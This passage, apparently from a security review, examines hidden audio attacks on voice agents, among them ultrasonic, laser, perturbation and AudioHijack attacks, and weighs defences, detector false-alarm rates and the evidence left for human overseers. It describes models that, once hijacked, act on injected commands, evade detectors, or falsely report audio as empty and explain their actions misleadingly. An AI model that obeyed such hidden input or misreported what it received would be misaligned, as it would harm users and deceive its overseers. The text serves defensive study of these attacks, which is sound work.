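Hussain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. Defences that simply distort the recording, such as by storing each sample less precisely, were easier to get past. Two other defences held up better because they reduce the recording to a compact description of how the speech sounds and rebuild it from that. The attacker's change has to survive in the description, and the researchers found that this required noise a listener would clearly hear.

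WaveGuard did poorly against AudioHijack. Chen and colleagues adapted it to audio-language models using four of its distortions, and all four scored below 0.6, little better than guessing. They suggest that the distortions failed to remove changes that imitate echo. They also had to replace the comparison of transcripts, because an audio-language model writes answers, and two good answers to the same question can use different words. They instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to possible words, but these were unstable even for clean recordings.

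The low scores therefore apply to a modified WaveGuard. The four distortions included only one of the two that had resisted an informed attacker. The original method remains an option for an agent that uses a separate recogniser, because such an agent still produces transcripts to compare.

Chen and colleagues had more success when they hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much its word probabilities changed. The method scored between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how much they hid. When they set the detector to miss attacks at the same rate as it flagged clean recordings, that rate was 21% to 36%.

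### Removing what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, start from the view that attackers will always find some input that fools a recogniser. They try to make sure that people can hear it. Dompteur takes the masking thresholds that attackers use to hide their changes and deletes whatever falls below them before recognition. It keeps a sound only if:

loudness at (time, pitch) > masking threshold at (time, pitch) + Φ

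With Φ at 0 dB, Dompteur removes only sounds below the hearing thresholds. A higher Φ also removes faint sounds that people might hear. Dompteur also discards all sound below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz. The researchers retrained Kaldi on speech filtered in this way so that it learned to recognise speech without the missing parts.

An ordinary recogniser uses sound that people can't hear. When the researchers removed the inaudible parts from clean test recordings, unmodified Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.9% to 8.7%. Dompteur's error rate on the same filtered recordings was 6.1% with Φ at 0 dB. The strictest filtering they tried, at 14 dB, raised this to 7.8%, so strong protection adds about two wrong words in every hundred.

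The attacker in their main trial knew everything about Dompteur, fed it files directly and tried to make it transcribe 50 recordings as the same short sentence. The table gives the most successful result over several versions of the attack, using the quietest successful change for each recording:

| Φ | Successful attacks | Average level of the added sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB below the speech |
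| 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB below |
| 6 dB | 46 of 50 | 4.7 dB above |
| 9 dB | 27 of 50 | 7.1 dB above |
| 12 dB | 2 of 50 | 15.6 dB above |
| 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

The attack on ordinary Kaldi failed more often than the attack on the mildest version of Dompteur because it had to stay mostly under the masking threshold. The paper's main result, that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.3 dB more noise, compares the first row with the 12 dB row and so is based on two successful recordings. The figures for 6 and 9 dB are better supported, and at those settings the changes were still louder than the speech meant to hide them.

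Music hid the attacks better. With Φ at 12 dB, only 3 of 50 attacks that added sound to music succeeded, but in those three the added sound averaged 1.9 dB below the music.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested whether people noticed the attacks by asking 355 online participants to rate the quality of six recordings of speech, music and birdsong. Participants rated six versions of each recording from 0 to 100: the original, a deliberately noisy copy, an attack on ordinary Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur with Φ at 0, 6 and 12 dB. The researchers chose the cleanest attacks they had for the 12 dB setting, which made the test harder for Dompteur. Participants could still easily tell the attacks on Dompteur from the originals and from the attacks on Kaldi. The version accounted for about 77% of the variation in ratings.

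Participants could compare the versions, whereas a user with only the altered file would probably hear the noise but might blame a bad connection. Eisenhofer and colleagues say they eventually want to force attackers to make the command itself understandable to people, which Dompteur doesn't yet do. Dompteur also offers little protection when an agent collects recordings that nobody plays.

### Checking who is speaking

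A command spoken over the user passes through all this filtering because it is real speech. Liu and colleagues therefore built a defence for AudioAgentSecurity that looks for a second speaker. It separates the recording into two tracks, the user's voice and whatever remains. It then measures how similar the two voices are and transcribes the second track to check for meaningful words, not just laughter or noise. It blocks the input only if the second track is loud enough, sounds like a different person and contains something that could be an instruction. Users don't have to register their voices first.

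The defence lowered the success of all ten attack methods:

| Method | Without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic carrier | 82% | 34% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| Pulses | 76% | 25% |
| Changed speed | 42% | 20% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Noise texture | 49% | 6% |
| High frequency | 71% | 2% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 33% | 2% |
| Inverted spectrum | 8% | 1% |
| Whisper | 6% | 1% |

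The average success rate of the attacks fell from 49% to 14%, but an attacker who chose the best method would still succeed about a third of the time. The result for the ultrasonic carrier is puzzling. Liu and colleagues report that the defence detected more than 80% of attacks for several methods, and that it worked well against the ultrasonic carrier. If it had blocked more than 80% of those attacks, fewer than 20% could have succeeded.

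To measure false alarms, they mixed 200 harmless commands with each of six kinds of recorded background noise. The defence blocked none of the commands in a station and no more than 1.5% in street traffic, on a bus or in a park. It blocked 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room where several people were talking. Without a registered voice, the defence can't distinguish an attacker from a colleague. This is a serious limitation because meetings are one of the main places where people use agents that listen.

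Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a blocked command, but concede that frequent requests would be a burden. They also expect the check to be less reliable if the attacker replays the user's own voice or clones it well, as SUAD's attack is designed to do.

### Asking for a second recording

A speaker check cannot detect interference that only confuses a model, because the interference contains no command. For the low-frequency attack, Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a detector that compares a recording's mix of frequencies with those of typical clean and disrupted recordings. If the recording looks disrupted, the system asks the user to repeat the request. It then gives the model both recordings and instructs it to rely only on what is intelligible and consistent between them.

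Average accuracy across six models rose from 28.5% to 46.1% when the second recording was clean, and rose less when the interference continued. The method also helped against other kinds of noise and attack, and matched or beat the alternatives in 19 of 24 comparisons. These tests, like the attack itself, were simulated.

The detector raised many false alarms on unfamiliar material. After the researchers trained it on audiobook readings, it caught every disrupted recording in a set of emotional speech, but only 59% of its alarms were correct. In a test with 100 disrupted and 100 clean recordings, this would mean that it also flagged 69 of the clean ones. More varied training reduced the false alarms to the equivalent of about 23.

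After a false alarm, the user has to repeat a sentence, which can also affect the answer. When the researchers requested a second recording for every clean input, most scores barely changed, but Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on general audio questions fell from 75% to 62%. The defence also needs someone who can repeat what they said, so it can't be used when an agent is processing a recording of last week's meeting.

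### Inside the model

Chen and colleagues tried three defences that rely on the model itself. They first added a warning to Voxtral-Mini's prompt, with examples of normal and hijacked conversations. In most categories of misbehaviour, the attack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points. The attacker had not designed the altered recordings to overcome a warning, so the drop might be even smaller against an attacker who expected one.

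They then asked the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. The check worked better on openly malicious replies, but it almost always missed attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim that it couldn't hear the audio, because such replies still appear to address the request. To protect an agent with tools, the check would also have to finish before the agent acts.

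The best results came from detecting the shift in attention that AudioHijack causes. Chen and colleagues measured how much attention each part of the model gave to the recording and to the user's request, and trained a simple classifier on the difference. The classifier caught 93% of attacks (its recall), and 98% of its alarms were real (its precision).

When the attacker knew about the detector, the detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, so it missed almost a third of attacks. Avoiding detection lowered the attack's success rate by no more than ten percentage points. The detector also needs access to the model's internal workings. A company that runs the model has this access, but a customer who only sends it recordings usually doesn't.

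### How many alarms would be real

A precision of 0.98 seems to mean that an alarm is almost certainly real. But precision depends on how common attacks are among the recordings tested, and they are probably far rarer in ordinary use. If half of the test recordings were attacks, then for every 100 attacks there were 100 clean recordings, and the detector's false alarms follow from its precision:

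0.98 = 93 ÷ (93 + false alarms), so false alarms ≈ 1.9

That is a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Now suppose that one clip in 10,000 contains an attack, a figure chosen only for illustration. Among a million clips, 100 would contain an attack:

Real alarms: 100 × 0.93 = 93

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.019 ≈ 19,000

Share of alarms that are real: 93 ÷ 19,093 ≈ 0.5%

Only about one alarm in 200 would be real, even though the detector is as good as it was in the test. Someone whose agent processed 50 clips a day would get about one false alarm a day and one real alarm every seven months.

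The same calculation gives worse results for the other two cases, again assuming a balanced test for the attention detector:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms on clean clips | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 93% | 1.9% | 1 in 200 |
| Attention, informed attacker | 69% | 7.7% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Model reviews its own answer | 28% | 4% | 1 in 1,400 |

The higher false-alarm rate in the second row is odd, because clean clips don't change when an attacker adapts. Chen and colleagues may have retrained the classifier. With the original false-alarm rate, about one alarm in 280 would be real.

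The detector would be more useful where attacks are more common. If one clip in 100 were an attack, perhaps among files from unknown senders, about a third of its alarms would be real. Requiring two detectors to agree also removes many false alarms. If the attention detector and the model's self-review made errors independently, about one joint alarm in 30 would be real at the original attack rate. But requiring both to raise an alarm would catch only 26% of attacks.

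MetaGuardian, SUAD's defence and Dompteur avoid this problem because they change every sound, whether or not there is an attack, instead of raising alarms. But every user has to put up with their drawbacks, which are a bulky cover for MetaGuardian, a constant high-pitched signal for SUAD's defence and a less accurate transcript for Dompteur.

If one clip in 10,000 were an attack, the attention detector could wrongly flag only about one clean clip in 11,000 for half of its alarms to be real. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, researchers would have to run it on more than 32,000 clean clips without a false alarm. The trials of the speaker check used 200 commands for each kind of noise, so its perfect score in station noise is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.5%.

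## What a human overseer can still check

People who supervise an agent need to see what instructions it received, judge what it does and step in before it causes harm. The overseer of a text agent can at least reread the email or web page. But Ling and colleagues note that voice interactions pass quickly and typically leave the user no record to look at before the system acts. The overseer of a voice agent therefore depends on whatever the device or other software saved, and its usefulness varies with the attack.

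### Four places to look

An overseer can listen in the room, replay the device's recording, read a transcript or inspect a spectrogram. A spectrogram is a picture of a recording, with time running across, pitch running upwards and brighter areas marking stronger sound. In the table, "tested" means researchers measured or observed the result, and "inferred" means it follows from how the attack works.

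| Attack | In the room | Replaying the recording | Reading a transcript | Inspecting a spectrogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic command | Usually nothing to hear (tested) | The command as speech (inferred) | The command as text (tested) | Ordinary speech with faint traces below 50 Hz (tested with software) |
| Laser command | Nothing to hear, perhaps a spot of light (inferred) | The command as speech, with some noise (inferred) | The command as text (tested) | Extra low-pitched noise and no echo (tested with software) |
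| Masked perturbation | Speech or music, perhaps with noise, but rarely the command (tested) | The same (tested) | The attacker's text from the targeted recogniser (tested); probably the original words from a different one (inferred) | Irregular marks, or what looks like room echo (tested on examples) |
| Low-frequency interference | Probably nothing (inferred) | Almost nothing (tested) | Wrong words, but no command (tested in simulation) | Strong energy below 20 Hz (tested in simulation) |

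Someone in the room may learn more by watching the device than by listening. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) lists three signs of a laser attack: the device's indicator lights, its spoken reply and the spot of light on its case. An attacker can hide the reply by turning the volume down, and the spot by using an infrared laser. The researchers could not see the spot with the naked eye when they tried an infrared laser from 30 cm. The indicator lights remain, though an agent that runs on a laptop or reads files may not have any.

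Closing a window helps against ultrasound but not against light. Roy, Shen and colleagues could attack a device from outside a house only if the windows were open. Sugawara and colleagues sent commands from a bell tower to a smart speaker 75 m away, through a closed double-glazed window, with a laser no stronger than an ordinary pointer.

Replaying the recording should reveal an ultrasonic command because the microphone has already turned it into speech. The evidence comes from speech recognisers rather than human listeners. Roy, Shen and colleagues found that a recogniser transcribed their attack recordings about as accurately as real speech, and *DolphinAttack* counted only commands that the recogniser transcribed in full. People can usually understand speech that a recogniser can transcribe, but the voice may sound rough. VRIFLE is an exception because its ultrasound carries a perturbation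 instead of a spoken command.

### What a spectrogram can show

The microphone's distortion leaves a trace in the recording. Squaring the incoming signal produces the voice, m, plus a weaker term, ½m². Suppose that m is a single pitch whose strength, a, changes slowly:

m² = (a cos A)² = ½a² + ½a² cos 2A

The first part, ½a², follows the loudness of the voice, which rises and falls only a few times a second, so it appears at very low frequencies, where real speech has almost no energy. The second part is a tone at twice the original pitch.

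Roy, Shen and colleagues built a detector around this trace. It checks whether the energy below 50 Hz rises and falls with the voice, and whether the recording's positive peaks are larger than its negative ones. Measuring the energy alone would not be enough, because fans, air conditioning and wind also produce it. They collected five hours of human commands and seven hours of attacks. The detector caught 99% of attacks that had not been modified to evade it, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The researchers say they have no proof that attackers can't evade it, and Ning and colleagues later found that features of this kind vary a good deal between microphones.

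A person looking at the picture would have a harder time. Software makes a spectrogram by cutting the recording into short slices, and it can separate two pitches only if they differ by at least roughly this much:

smallest difference in pitch ≈ 1 ÷ length of a slice

An overseer who views a recording's spectrogram with the default settings could easily miss the attack's low-frequency trace. Speech software often uses slices of about 25 milliseconds, which give a frequency resolution of 40 Hz, so everything below 40 Hz falls into the bottom row or two of the spectrogram. Slices of a quarter of a second give a resolution of 4 Hz, which is enough to show the trace, but they blur the words.

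Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that less than 0.1% of the energy in low-frequency interference lay between 20 Hz and 8 kHz. It is therefore also almost inaudible in ordinary playback, but it stands out in a spectrogram with fine enough detail at the lowest frequencies.

In *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks*, Ali, Khuttan and colleagues (2023) compared laser commands with speech by recording 19 people speaking five commands to a Google smart speaker, then sending the same recordings to it by laser. The laser versions had extra noise at low and middle pitches, and they had no echo because no sound had travelled through the room. A classifier labelled 98% of recordings correctly when the researchers split all 190 at random into training and test sets, and 100% when the test speakers were not in the training data.

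These tests were small, and all the recordings came from one experimental setup. The hardest test, with new speakers and new sentences, used only 20 recordings, and a perfect score on 20 is consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. When Ali and colleagues cut recordings into one-second pieces, as a system would have to do to find a laser command inside a longer conversation, accuracy fell to 80% at best.

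Masked perturbations are the hardest to see in a spectrogram. Chen and colleagues compared spectrograms of recordings they had altered in different ways. Changes added directly to the sound left bright, irregular marks, while changes shaped like echo looked much like natural echo in the same recording. An overseer normally lacks the unaltered version that the researchers had for comparison, and would not be suspicious of echo in a meeting recording.

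Comparing the recording with the transcript can reveal more than checking either alone. If the attack targeted a speech recogniser, the overseer hears one sentence on replay and reads another in the transcript. If the attack used low-frequency interference, the overseer hears clear speech but finds errors in the transcript that the sound doesn't explain. Both comparisons require someone to listen to the recording, which takes as long as the original conversation.

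### Who wrote the transcript?

A pipeline's transcript contains the same words its language model received. If a product built on an audio-language model displays a transcript, that transcript comes either from a separate recogniser or from the model itself.

A transcript from a hijacked model is weak evidence of what the audio contains. AudioHijack can make a model output that the audio is empty, so an overseer who asks for a full transcript might get that response instead.

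An overseer who asks the model why it sent an email can't rely on the answer, because the model produces it from the altered recording and from its own earlier replies, which may already contain the attacker's text. A plausible explanation is therefore no evidence that the user wanted the action. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to review its own answers, it caught only 28% of attacks.

A recogniser with no connection to the agent is a better source. If someone gave a command by ultrasound, laser or ordinary speech, the recogniser should transcribe it, and the overseer can ask who said it. If the attacker hid a perturbation that works only on the agent, the recogniser should transcribe the original conversation, and the overseer can see that nobody asked for the email the agent sent.

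The second use works only if the perturbation doesn't also affect the recogniser, so the recogniser needs to differ from the agent's model. AudioHijack still worked fairly often on a model with the same audio encoder as its original target, and perturbations made for one Whisper model have caused errors in others. A recogniser from a different developer, with a different encoder, would probably be safer, but none of these studies tested one as a check on a hijacked audio-language model. The recogniser also has to handle several languages, or it may transcribe a command in an unsupported language as nonsense.

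It is more practical to start from the agent's actions than to compare the two accounts word by word. For each email, payment or download, the overseer looks for a request for it in the independent transcript. If the agent took three actions after a meeting, the overseer has three things to check. A word-by-word comparison would not work because people speak about 9,000 words in an hour-long meeting, and a recogniser that gets 5% of them wrong makes about 450 errors.

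Software could do part of this search. If another language model reads the transcript, it should have no tools, because it might also follow a command transcribed from the audio.

### Asking before acting

A record helps only after the agent has acted. To stop an action, a person needs a chance to refuse it. There is some evidence that asking for confirmation works, since Voxtral-Mini's requests for it interrupted many of the attacks in the calendar-and-email test. But a hijacked model can't be trusted to ask. Developers should build the confirmation step into the software that runs the tools, so that no email goes out without a person's approval, whatever the model writes.

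A spoken PIN is one way to confirm a command, but it can be weak. Sugawara and colleagues tested a smart lock that placed no limit on wrong guesses. Each spoken attempt took about 13 seconds, so trying every four-digit PIN would take:

10,000 × 13 seconds = 130,000 seconds ≈ 36 hours

Amazon's Alexa allowed three wrong PIN attempts before it required the phone app, so someone guessing at random had a 0.03% chance of success. But anyone who overhears the PIN can reuse it. Sugawara and colleagues suggest asking a simple random question instead. An attacker behind a closed window can't hear the question, so they can't answer it, though the researchers warn that extra questions make a product less pleasant to use.

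Approving an agent's actions takes more attention than it may seem. If, for illustration, an agent takes 20 actions a day and one in 10,000 comes from an attacker, a user who has to approve everything would see one malicious request in about 500 days. By then the user would have approved thousands of harmless ones, and few people would still be reading carefully. If the software requires approval only for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, and these make up a tenth of the actions, the user would review 1,000 requests in that time instead of 10,000. These would still include the malicious request, provided that the attacker wanted one of those actions.

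A user can answer every question the assistant asks and still approve the wrong thing. In the Gemini notification case of 2026, the assistant did not read out the request that users were approving. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) describes the flaw as a split between what the user hears and what the assistant's security check examines. The attack got around the fixes for an earlier attack on Gemini that the same researchers had reported.

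SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reports that the assistant could then operate devices in the home, start video calls or store false information in its long-term memory. The article singles out hands-free use, such as driving, where the user can't look at a screen. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence of real attacks, although the entry in the OECD's incident monitor is titled *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026).

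The case matters for every voice agent, even though it involved no hidden sound, because details are hard to check by ear. Listening to an assistant read out a full web address or a long message is tedious, so designers shorten what it says, and an attacker can use the part left out. A safer confirmation states the exact action, recipient and content, and the user's approval covers only that action. If the details are too long to read aloud, the software can hold the action until the user can look at a screen.

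### Safeguards that do not depend on hearing

An attacker who controls only sound can't tap a screen. Sugawara and colleagues assume that their attacker can't press a button or get the owner to unlock a phone. They note that the phone apps for Siri and Alexa required the user to unlock the phone before unlocking a front door or switching off an alarm. Requiring confirmation on a screen should work equally well against ultrasound, lasers and altered files, although none of these studies measured how often people would approve a malicious request shown there. The software, not the agent, has to write the on-screen description of the request, or the attacker may influence that too.

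Another safeguard is to treat all sound as untrusted data, which the agent may analyse but not obey. This suits an agent that receives typed requests about recordings. The two models in *Render Before Reading* received such requests and followed few of the malicious spoken instructions. AudioHijack's recordings contain no spoken instruction for a model to ignore, so the software has to enforce the rule. For instance, once the agent has processed an outside recording, the software could block every outgoing message until the user approves it.

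The rule is too strict for an agent that takes requests by voice, because the user's own instructions arrive as sound. A developer could let voice alone trigger harmless actions, such as setting a timer, and require a tap for the rest. This would make the agent somewhat less convenient for people who can't use their hands, who are among those who benefit most from voice control.

Narrow permissions limit the damage if everything else fails. The risk from a hijacking attempt is roughly a product:

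chance of harm = chance that the model attempts the action × chance that the system permits it × chance that nobody stops it

In the calendar-and-email test, the first factor averaged about 79% across three models. The chance of harm would fall to about 8% if users refused nine out of ten malicious requests, and to zero if the agent had no email tool, however good the attack. An agent that summarises recordings needs neither a calendar nor an email account, so its developer can remove both.

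Permissions have to cover every way to get the same result. Sugawara and colleagues found that voice assistants required a PIN to unlock some front doors but often opened the garage without one. Smart speakers from Google and Amazon also blocked purchases by unfamiliar voices but let those voices unlock doors.

An action log records each tool call, its exact content, its time and the input that came before it. The software that runs the tools should write the log, and the agent should be unable to change it. The log then remains reliable even when the model's own account is not, because the software records the calls it actually ran. The log will show that the agent emailed a stranger, but an overseer also needs the audio to find out why.

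That audio has to be the version that the model received. MP3 compression destroyed the hidden text in the altered recordings of Schönherr and colleagues, so an archive of compressed files might contain no trace of an attack that had worked. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second, with two bytes per sample, takes up:

16,000 × 2 × 3,600 ≈ 115 million bytes an hour

Storage on that scale is cheap. Privacy is the larger concern, because the archive would hold the voices of colleagues, visitors and children who never chose to use the agent. One compromise is to delete recordings after a few days unless they led to a sensitive action.

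Developers can also make actions reversible. The agent can save an email as a draft, hold a payment overnight or move a file to a bin instead of deleting it. The delay has to be longer than the user usually takes to read the log, or it gives no protection. Actions whose harm can't be undone, such as sharing a person's live location or unlocking a door, need approval first. The Gemini case is a reason to let users inspect and restore the agent's memory too, since one false entry could affect many later conversations.

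None of this helps much against low-frequency interference, which makes an agent give wrong answers within its permitted role. A nurse who dictates a note or a manager who requests a summary still has to compare the result with what people said.

### What standards and the law ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a revised taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It separates direct attacks, in which the user writes the malicious prompt, from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants it in material that the model processes. Most of the attacks on voice agents are indirect. NIST accepts that current defences are incomplete and suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model processes untrusted input. The document is voluntary and sets no test that a product must pass.

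OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It recommends granting minimal permissions, requiring human approval for high-risk actions and keeping outside content clearly separate. Under the heading "excessive agency", it also warns against giving a model more tools, access or independence than its task requires. This advice is also voluntary. It suits audio well because most of it does not depend on recognising an attack.

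Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act are the most relevant to human oversight and hidden commands, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and the provider must take account of people's tendency to trust machines too readily. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It covers attempts by outsiders to exploit a system's weaknesses and mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which would include adversarial perturbations.

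An agent that listens to job interviews and ranks the applicants would be high-risk under the Act, but an ordinary assistant that reads a calendar and sends email usually is not. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. On that timetable, neither article applies yet.

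Article 14 also leaves a practical gap. A provider could supply a stop button and train the overseer to use it, but the overseer would have no reason to press it when the room is silent and the agent appears to be working normally. Effective oversight of a voice agent would require the provider to supply some evidence of what the agent received, such as an independent transcript.

### How much does sound add to the risk?

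Ordinary text injection is arguably the larger danger. Anyone can send a malicious email or message to thousands of people for free, while an ultrasonic attack needs equipment near each victim and AudioHijack needs access to a related model. Both models in *Render Before Reading* followed the same instructions far more often when they were written than when they were spoken. A search found no confirmed victims of inaudible commands. Even the best-documented hijacking of a voice assistant in 2026, the Gemini case, used text.

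On this view, a company should protect its agent against injection in general, which will also cover attacks through sound. Permissions, logs and confirmation on a screen work the same way whether the instruction came from a web page or a loudspeaker. Money would do more good spent on limiting what the agent can do than on ultrasonic detectors.

That argument is right about priorities, but it overlooks that several general safeguards work less well for sound. A perturbation contains no malicious wording for a classifier to detect, so a classifier like the one Google improved after the Gemini case would miss it. An investigator can search a text agent's inputs for a suspicious phrase in seconds, but an audio-language model may leave no text to search. Voice approval is also weaker than on-screen approval because the attacker may be able to use the same channel.

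Audio attacks and text injection put different people at risk, too. Text injection arrives in messages and documents that the agent opens. Sound can also come through the agent's microphone from a stranger nearby or a television, and a user can't prevent that by being careful about which files to open.

A company with a limited budget would do best to start with permissions and screen approval, which address both kinds of injection. Unlike a text agent, an agent that listens also needs a transcript from an independent recogniser, a short archive of uncompressed input and a rule that voice alone can't authorise anything serious. Special microphones and ultrasonic detectors make the most sense where an attacker has a strong reason to target a particular room.
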